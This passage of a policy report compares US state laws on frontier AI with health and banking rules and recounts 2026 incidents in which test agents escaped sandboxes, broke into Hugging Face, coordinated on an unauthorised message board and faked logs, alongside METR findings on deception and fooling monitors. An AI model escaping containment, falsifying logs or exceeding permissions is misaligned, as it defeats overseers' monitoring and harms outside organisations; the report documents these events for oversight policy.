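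A compliance audit checks whether a developer kept its promises, not whether its model is safe. A developer could promise a weak test, run it on time and pass. Audits would be most useful where a developer has made specific promises, such as limits on which internal models can change training code. California's penalties already give companies a reason to promise little, and Illinois's audit could add to it.

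How much the audit reveals about internal models also depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who sees only the framework and the summaries can confirm that they exist and are consistent. To check their accuracy, the auditor would need the full risk assessments, the monitoring logs and a list of models in use, including any the developer left out of its summaries. Auditors may also be reluctant to press a company that pays them, a conflict of interest Bauer-Kahan raised about evaluators in California.

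Under the Illinois bill, developers must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions and send copies to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), written before Pritzker signed the bill. They must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five more years. If Illinois follows California in defining deployment as supply to a third party, it is unclear how long developers must keep the report for a model that only staff use.

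Hoodline reports that the audits start in 2027. Later accounts by law firms, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, give 1 January 2028. The duty to have a framework starts on the same date, so the first auditors will have a framework to check.

Most of the other duties start in 2027. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large frontier developers will send regular summaries of their internal-use assessments to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and will report incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. For the first year, Illinois will therefore receive summaries without requiring the framework that would normally determine which assessments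 a developer makes. This should matter little for companies that already have a framework under California's law.

### Employees who report problems

Illinois requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's Act has no whistleblower section. James's office nevertheless urged AI workers in September 2026 to report "dangerous and potentially illegal activity", according to Legal 500. Workers who respond must rely on New York's other laws for protection against dismissal. The lack of a whistleblower section makes it less likely that anyone will tell the state about a false summary of internal use.

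Connecticut has a narrower law than the other three states, concerned with internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### The three main laws compared

The duties below apply to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers in California and New York must also report incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
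| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Trigger for a public report on a model | External deployment | External deployment | External deployment |
| Recipient of confidential filings | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | State emergency agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours |
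| Internal-use duty | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary within 30 days of each quarter's end, or on an agreed schedule | Regular summaries |
| Required outside check | None | None | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate maximum for repeat violations |

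Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will deploy and operate their models in all three states. This is persuasive for products, because a company that sells one model across the country has little reason to report incidents more slowly in California than in New York.

The argument is weaker for internal models, which a developer can confine to one state. If only staff in California build and use a model, New York's Act probably does not apply, and the developer could take California's 15 days to report an incident. The Illinois audit might still help if the auditor examines how the company manages internal use as a whole, but a developer could argue that the audit does not cover a model with no connection to Illinois.

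## What became known about internal systems in 2026

Two events in 2026 gave outsiders an unusually close view of AI that developers had kept in-house. In May, METR published a review of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had volunteered. In July, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the intrusion. No law required the review, and California officials concluded that their state's law did not require a report on the break-in either.

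### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It switched off some of the safeguards in its products, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

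| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices such activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
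| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
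| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did. It had also reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

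The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI might have found the link alone, since the credentials pointed to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face's records made the link much more certain, and a smaller company might not have had such records or noticed the intrusion.

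OpenAI had earlier chances to act. It first saw unauthorised internet access about eight weeks before the attack was discovered. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July response did not know how extensively the agents were communicating with one another. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### The model that OpenAI never meant to release

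OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the intrusion as an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had trained it to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents, and a small number of staff used it for research. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, repeating some of the intrusion and copying some private test data.

The technical report describes a third model, also internal-only, from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra. On 19 July, agents running this model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. This did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack, but it set off the wider investigation.

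California does not require a transparency report until a developer deploys a model externally, so no public report on the main model was due before the incident. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, so none will be due unless the company changes its plans. A report on GPT-5.6 Sol would also have given little warning, because it would have described the product, and OpenAI says the product's system-level safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe.

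Only a few people used this model, yet it drove the most serious incident any developer had disclosed by then. The number of users would therefore be a poor test of "extensive" internal use under California's law. Those few people used the model for research, which also bears on Andrš's question of whether EU law covered it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, access to evidence about how the agents behaved. Their 91-page report is the main independent account of the incident. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs.

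OpenAI also limited the investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period starting on 7 July. Both periods leave out May, when an OpenAI team first noticed the problem. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage.

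Readers therefore have an independent account of the agents but rely mostly on OpenAI for an account of its staff. The company was fairly candid in places, volunteering the unflattering detail of the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. But nobody outside the company could establish who had known what in May, or whether managers had weighed the risk of restarting the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and testing.

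### Whether the state laws required a report

California's law was in force throughout, but New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027. There were no reports of injuries or of damage approaching $1 billion, so three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, also rules them out. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer, and LawAI doubts that the incident met every condition for it.

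The faked logs are the best evidence of deception. If the agents altered the logs to mislead OpenAI's monitors, their conduct meets the definition's requirement of using a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the incident as exempt because it happened during a safety evaluation. That reading is probably too broad, because the law exempts deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was using ExploitGym to elicit hacking against practice targets, not to get a model to falsify records.

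The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not define how large an increase is material. The agents were trying to get test answers, and OpenAI found that they had taken only limited private data. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and wrote that such agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed, which a regulator could cite against the company.

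State officials decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said the state knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosure.

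Snow did not explain how the office had applied each of the four categories, and others at the hearing described the law as narrower than it is. The background paper for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said that a loss of control had to threaten either 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, although the statute requires only one death or injury.

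Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published the evidence about faked logs. The office may have reconsidered since, but its next reported statement was no more specific. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI's representative at the hearing, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident until the company had finished its investigation.

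The state may still change its view. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces the law, has announced an investigation into the incident. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to amend the law so that developers must monitor models in training or testing for this kind of conduct.

### When a report would have been due

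If the incident had qualified, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" it, and at least three dates could count as the discovery. The table shows the deadline for each date under California's 15-day limit and under New York's 72-hour limit, as if New York's law had already been in force.

| Possible date of discovery | What OpenAI knew | California deadline | New York deadline |
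|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a test were probing its research network | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

Once OpenAI knew about the attack, it made a public statement sooner than either law would have required. The statement came on 21 July, which would have been before both deadlines if the period had started on 20 July.

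The two earlier dates matter more for prevention. A 72-hour deadline from either would have expired before agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, while California's 15-day deadline would have expired during or after the attack. But as far as OpenAI knew, the earlier events harmed nobody outside the company, so they too could have qualified only as deception that raised catastrophic risk. A faster deadline does little good while most warning signs fall outside the definition. To prevent the attack, the state would also have needed to act on the report within days.

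The confidential summaries of internal use might have been another route to disclosure, because staff were using the main model for research. On California's standard schedule, a summary would have been due around the end of June, within days of the first alert. However, the company could have left the alert out if nobody had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

The public would not have seen either document. Even legislators may receive incident reports with trade secrets removed, as CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect.

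### Incidents at other companies and in Australia

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. Some of the organisations had names very similar to the fictional targets' names.

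Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. It noticed the intrusions only when it looked for them, at most nine days after OpenAI's announcement. A confidential report from OpenAI to the state would not have prompted that search unless officials had passed on a warning. This is a practical reason to tell other developers about incidents quickly, even if the details stay private.

Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. California's incident definition covers only frontier models, so the state could not have required a report about that model, whatever it had done.

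Meta disclosed a similar escape within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. More cases from OpenAI emerged later. In early September, Reuters linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that California's law did not cover the incident.

An Australian government health portal was also breached in June 2026. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, discusses the breach together with a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach.

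Only California's law was in force in June. Under that law, unauthorised access to a health portal is not by itself a critical safety incident, even if it exposes patients' records. If the breach did qualify, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days of discovering it.

That deadline does not limit how long a developer can take to discover a breach, so one that notices after two months and reports it the next day has still complied. New York's 72-hour deadline has the same weakness. A report to California also would not have ensured that Australia heard about the breach, because California's law does not require developers to notify victims.

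### METR's review of four companies

METR's review did not depend on anything going wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the period from 16 February to 16 March and examines the risk from agents that developers use internally. METR called it a pilot and followed these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out as it works.
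2. Each company answered METR's need for background with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

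The companies could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it, and METR made minor corrections. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which some companies had to approve its evaluation reports before publication.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust.

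METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges that METR ran, and on companies' private accounts of incidents involving their own agents. It also drew on an exercise in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once. METR inferred that a current model would find it very difficult to do the same, because it has to reason in writing on hard tasks.

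METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived their users or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The July incident fits this pattern well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

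### What the review could not establish

OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June, after METR's assessment period had ended, so METR could not have examined the final form of the model that attacked Hugging Face. METR did warn that it expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months.

The report is also little help in judging which company is safest. METR let the companies redact or anonymise their information and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. According to the report, METR's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR itself judged what was important, and it acknowledges removing some interesting supporting details without a note.

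Companies could also withdraw at any point before they approved the release of their information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four participants joined and then left, for example because the questions might have revealed something embarrassing.

METR says it accepted these terms because it depends on good relations with the companies. It also says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR could test the models it received, but it was much less able to check whether a company had described its monitoring accurately or reported every incident. The technical findings therefore deserve more confidence than any impression that the companies were forthcoming.

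METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its August investigation with Redwood examined a single incident, and its November assessment of Anthropic examined how much AI had accelerated that one company's research, so neither was the second round.

### Incident, review and company reports compared

Developers also voluntarily publish information about internal use. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude performs are the most detailed example, and METR has reviewed the company's assessment of the risks from automated research. The table compares such reports with the other two sources.

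| | Hugging Face incident | METR's review | Developers' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the information appeared | The victim detected an attack and disclosed it | Four companies agreed to take part | The developer decided to publish |
| What the public learned | Dates, named companies, the role of an unreleased model, some staff decisions | A general judgement of risk across four companies | Figures on use, and descriptions of tests and safeguards |
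| Who limited the contents | OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation | Companies controlled their non-public information | The developer |
| Main gap | How managers handled the early warnings | Differences between companies | Anything the developer left out |

The incident produced by far the most specific information. Before July, outsiders could read that internal models might have fewer safeguards than products and might exceed their permissions. Afterwards, they could read the dates on which a particular model had exceeded its permissions and the advice that let the test continue. But this information came out after the harm to Hugging Face, and because it covers one company during one summer, it cannot show how often such things happen elsewhere.

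METR's review is better suited to that question because it covered several companies under the same procedure and could be repeated on a schedule. It also came before the harm. But its warning was too general for a company like Hugging Face to do much with, and METR had promised the developers some discretion, which made a more specific warning difficult.

Company reports can appear most often and give the most exact figures, but the developer chooses what to measure. Anthropic's index shows how much research Claude leads, but not that a test had reached another organisation's systems. Anthropic disclosed that in a separate report, after a competitor's incident prompted it to look.

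The public had nothing comparable to the companies' voluntary disclosures from the state's confidential reporting portal. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but gave no number. She replied that those disclosures had probably been more useful to California than anything it would receive under SB 53.

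## How health care and banking treat tools built in-house

Hospitals, medical laboratories and banks also build tools for their own use, and their regulators disagree about whether safety rules should cover these tools. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to extend its medical-device rules to tests that laboratories make for themselves, but a court stopped it. The EU exempts hospitals' own tests from most duties if the hospital documents, justifies and publicly declares them. US bank supervisors' guidance on models has never depended on a sale, so it covers the models a bank builds as well as those it buys.

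Laboratories, hospitals and banks need official permission to operate, and inspectors can visit them. AI developers, by contrast, do not need a licence, and the California and New York laws do not expressly give officials a right to inspect internal models.

### The FDA's case for covering laboratories' own tests

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The Congressional Research Service gives genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening tests as examples. The laboratory receives a blood or tissue sample and sends back a result, but does not sell the test itself, much as an AI developer might keep a model in-house and sell the software the model writes.

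In 1976, Congress passed the law that set up the modern system for regulating medical devices. A company that sells test kits must register with the FDA, list its products, report malfunctions and injuries, and often get the agency's permission before selling a kit. The FDA maintained that the law also covered tests that laboratories made for their own use, but for decades it generally chose not to enforce the law for those tests.

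*Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (FDA, 2024) explained why the agency was ending its policy of leaving these tests alone. In 1976, laboratories mostly made tests in small volumes for local patients, and doctors in the same institution interpreted the results. By 2024, large companies were testing samples from across the country, often with complex software, and doctors were using the results to diagnose cancer and heart disease. The original reasons for the policy no longer applied to most of the tests. Internal AI may be changing in a similar way. It is easier to exempt a few researchers trying out a model than a company such as Anthropic, with about 30,000 agents at work.

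The FDA also had no reliable list of the tests in use. In one case it described, reports from several manufacturers showed that high-dose biotin, a vitamin supplement, was distorting the results of certain tests. The FDA's investigation led to the redesign of affected tests in its database. But laboratories' own tests were not in the database, so the agency could not tell which of them had the same fault. It warned in 2024 that some might still be giving wrong results.

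A regulator of internal AI would have the same difficulty. If one developer reported an escaped agent, officials would need to know which others were running similar models in order to warn them, and New York's register will not include that information.

The FDA had some evidence that laboratories' tests were less reliable than their makers claimed. New York State, which reviews such tests itself, reported that more than half of laboratories' original applications had problems, such as design flaws and inadequate validation data, that prevented approval. In one direct comparison with a test that the FDA had authorised, only seven of 19 laboratories correctly reported every genetic variant. Critics disputed the conclusion, but their reanalysis raised the number only to eight. Fierce Biotech's *FDA finalizes rule to bring lab-developed tests into the regulatory fold* quotes the agency as saying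 it knew of numerous tests that "caused or may have caused patient harm", including some used to choose cancer treatments.

### The laboratories' objections

The FDA received more than 6,500 comments on its proposal. Many opponents argued that the agency lacked the legal power to act, or that compliance would raise prices, hold back new tests and hurt small laboratories. AABB, an association for blood and biotherapies, joined a coalition against the rule. *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) repeats AABB's concern that the rule could have compromised patient care.

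Opponents also argued that laboratories already had a regulator. Under a 1988 law known as CLIA, laboratories need federal certification and undergo inspections. The FDA replied that inspectors focus more on how a laboratory operates than on whether a test's design is sound. Illinois's compliance audits of AI developers could have the same weakness.

As a concession, the agency planned to phase in the rule over four years, starting with incident reports after one year, then registration after two, and finally review before use. It also planned not to enforce the most expensive requirements for many tests already in use, so that patients would not lose access to them.

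The FDA's central estimates put the rule's annual benefits at $3.51 billion and its annual costs at $1.29 billion. But the benefits could have been as low as $0.99 billion and the costs as high as $3.56 billion, so the FDA could not rule out that the costs would exceed the benefits.

### Why the Texas court struck down the rule

Two laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled that the FDA had no authority over these tests. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*, Judge Sean Jordan relied mainly on three points:

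- The statute defines a device through a list of physical things, such as instruments, machines and reagents. A laboratory test is a professional service that staff perform with the help of such things.
- Congress had written a separate law for laboratories, CLIA, and given the job of enforcing it to a different agency.
- Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges must interpret a statute for themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading.

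The FDA had argued that whether something is a device does not depend on who makes it. The court could accept that and still rule against the agency, because its main objection was that a test service is not a device.

The ruling came five weeks before the rule's first stage was due to begin, so laboratories never had to send the new incident reports. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 its *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* restored the earlier wording. Congress could still give the agency the power it wanted, but the VALID Act, a bill to create a new system for overseeing diagnostic tests, has repeatedly failed to pass.

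The court decided the case on the FDA's authority, so the ruling gives little reason to think that the FDA was wrong about the risks. Its main lesson for AI is about how statutes are worded. California and New York are in a stronger position than the FDA was, because their statutes expressly mention internal use. The European Commission would be in a weaker position if it tried to apply the AI Act's duties on models to a purely internal model, because the Act's own-use wording covers only systems. EU courts interpret laws in their own way, but a developer would probably argue similarly that the regulator was stretching a law about products.

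The objection that a regulator already exists is much weaker for AI, since developers have no equivalent of CLIA certification. An internal AI agent can also harm a company that has no relationship with the developer and no reason to watch for it, whereas a wrong test result harms a patient whose doctor may notice that it does not fit the symptoms.

### The EU's conditions for hospitals' own tests

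In the EU, Article 5(5) of the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, exempts tests of this kind if a health institution makes them and uses them only within its own organisation. The tests must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I. The exemption has nine conditions, and the right-hand column of the table shows roughly what each would mean for an AI developer.

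| Condition for the health institution | Rough equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| It does not transfer the test to another legal entity | It keeps the model within one company |
| It makes and uses the test under an appropriate quality management system | It has a controlled process for testing and changing the model |
| Its laboratory complies with the standard EN ISO 15189 or applicable national rules | It meets a recognised standard for running internal models |
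| It justifies in its documentation why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs, or meets them well enough | It explains why staff cannot use a released model |
| It gives the authority information about the test's use on request, with reasons for making, modifying and using it | It answers a regulator's questions about internal use |
| It publishes a declaration that identifies the institution and the test, and explains any safety requirement the test does not fully meet | It publishes an entry for each internal model |
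| For the highest-risk tests, it documents the design, manufacture and performance in enough detail for the authority to check safety | It keeps a full risk file on its most capable models |
| It ensures that it makes each test as documented | It ensures that the model in use matches the file |
| It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems | It reviews incidents and corrects problems |

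National authorities can also demand further information, inspect the institution and restrict particular types of test. They can extend the detailed documentation requirement to lower-risk tests. The exemption does not cover tests made on an industrial scale, but the regulation does not define "industrial scale".

Most of the conditions already apply, but the one about equivalent tests doesn't start until 31 December 2030, after the EU twice gave hospitals more time. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the regulation to make the exemption more flexible.

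The public declaration would add the most to current AI law. It tells a patient or journalist that an in-house test exists and where it falls short. Neither California nor New York requires developers to identify an unreleased model in any public document. A declaration can also be short, because the hospital keeps the detailed evidence until an authority asks for it. But a hospital declares whether its test meets safety requirements listed in the regulation, and legislators have not agreed on such a list for internal AI. Developers would also object that a declaration could reveal an unannounced model to competitors, a concern hospitals seldom have.

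The condition about equivalent tests would work badly for AI. In a hospital, it limits the exemption to patients whom commercial tests serve poorly, such as those with rare diseases. A developer's best internal model is often more capable than anything on sale, so the developer could easily show that the model has no equivalent. The condition would then help exempt the most powerful models, which regulators most need to know about.

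The ban on transfers also protects less in AI than in medicine. A test kept in-house mainly affects the hospital's own patients, but a model kept in-house can write code for products with millions of users. Lawmakers who copied the exemption would therefore have to consider where a model's output goes as well as who can use the model.

### What sellers of predictive health software must disclose

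US health-software rules cover another kind of tool, software that predicts something about a patient, such as the risk of sepsis. In a rule known as HTI-1, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, or ONC (2024), changed the conditions for certifying electronic health records and similar software. A developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software must give users a set list of facts about it. The list covers:

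- what the tool predicts, and its intended users, patients and role in decisions
- known risks, and settings or uses for which it is unsuitable
- which data the developer trained it on, and how well those data represent different groups of patients
- how the developer tried to make it fair
- how accurate it was in testing, and whether anyone validated it on outside data
- how often the developer updates it and checks its performance

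Officials and journalists often call the list a "model card", but ONC specifies which facts it includes, while OMB does not do so for the model cards that federal agencies request. A similar list for the states' internal-use summaries would let officials compare one company's models with another's and see which questions a developer had left unanswered.

HTI-1 does not require any of this for a tool that a hospital builds itself. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies when a developer supplies the tool as part of certified software. Two hospitals could therefore use similar sepsis predictors on similar patients, and only the one that got its tool from a software company would be entitled to the list. The other hospital can ask its own data scientists, but a doctor on the ward may know no more about the tool than an outsider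 would. An AI developer's employee who relies on an internal model without having seen its test results is in a similar position.

Certification gives ONC some control over software companies, because hospitals need certified software to qualify for certain federal payments. AI developers have no comparable reason to submit an internal model for approval. The list also goes to users, who can choose not to rely on a tool that performed badly on patients like theirs. People whom an internal AI agent might harm cannot choose whether it is used, so a similar list would have to go to a regulator or the public.

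ONC, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model-card requirements and drop 34 of the 60 certification criteria. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In late August 2026, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described HTI-5 as a proposal, so the model-card requirements were still in force then. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their existing disclosures until the rule is final.

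The complaint about utility could also threaten the states' internal-use summaries. If nobody can show that the summaries changed a decision, a later legislature could easily repeal them.

### How bank supervisors treat models a bank builds

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to estimate how much they could lose in a recession. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of using models. The agencies treated a model built by the bank as the normal case. The guidance called for banks to test models, have independent staff challenge them, keep an inventory and review each model at least once a year. The same principles applied to vendor models, with adjustments because the bank might not be able to see how they worked.

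Bank supervisors worry about a bank making bad decisions, and a faulty model can cause those wherever it came from. The duty therefore depends on the model's use rather than its sale, which is the reverse of product law.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

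The new guidance still covers both built and bought models, but it is looser. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes an inventory of models in use or under development as common industry practice, and lets the timing of reviews vary with the model. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

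Several of its ideas would suit internal AI:

- **Testing before use.** A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, good practice is to tell the people affected about the model's limits and to restrict or monitor its use. California's law sets no such default.
- **Importance over headcount.** A model deserves closer scrutiny if its output affects major decisions or if it has a critical purpose. The number of users is not the test. This would have put OpenAI's internal research model near the top of the list although only a few staff used it.
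- **Independent challenge.** The reviewers need enough expertise and independence to judge the model, and enough standing in the company to get it changed.
- **An exception to the size limit.** The guidance can be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex. A similar exception in California's law could cover a company that trains powerful models but earns little revenue.

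Banking's non-binding guidance on in-house models depends on supervision that AI developers do not have. A bank needs a charter to operate, and federal law lets examiners see its records. They can ask for the model inventory, read the validation reports and question the staff who wrote them, whether or not the bank has announced anything. Supervisors usually keep what they learn confidential, so banking is a better precedent for informing regulators than for informing the public. If lawmakers gave AI developers similar guidance without examiners, companies could ignore it without anyone outside knowing.

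Banks also have more reason than AI developers to be careful with their models. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank that misjudges its borrowers loses its own money before its depositors or the deposit insurance fund suffer. An agent that escapes from an AI developer may harm another company first, as happened with Hugging Face. The developer still risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but supervisors have less reason to assume that self-interest will make it careful.

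The revised guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves what controls these systems need. If an AI agent writes the code for a new credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. The agent could have access to many other parts of the bank's software, and validating the scoring model would not reveal what the agent had done there. AI developers use the same kinds of system for their internal work, so the guidance has no specific advice on the tools where they would need it most.

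The supervisors may still address these systems. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, a July 2026 analysis by the consultancy CRA, reports that they plan a joint request for information on generative and agentic AI.

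## Proposals to require reports on internal systems

Congress has not passed a law requiring reports on internal AI systems, but senators, advocacy groups and developers have drafted rules that could lead to one. The drafts differ on whether developers would report regularly or only when asked, and on whether the rules would override state laws that already require confidential summaries of internal use. Researchers have worked out what a useful report would contain and when it should be due.

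### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938, on 29 September 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. Kwon and Casper point out that its two main provisions differ in scope:

- Section 4(a) requires developers to take part in the evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. It applies to anyone developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", whether or not they release it.
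- Section 4(b) bans developers that do not comply from deploying their systems. The bill defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer".

A company that trained a model only to automate its own research would arguably have to participate, if that research counts as use in commerce. If the company refused, the ban would have no effect because there would be no release to block. The Department would also need to know about the company before it could request anything. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could breach section 4(a) for years until a whistleblower came forward or it released the model.

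The bill would still give officials much deeper access than California's law does. With the weights, the Department could run its own tests instead of relying on a summary. Congress could fix part of the problem by requiring developers to notify the Department when a model passes a training threshold, as the EU already does.

S.2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. In October 2026 the committee's top Democrat released her own framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

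### Quarterly filings on automated research

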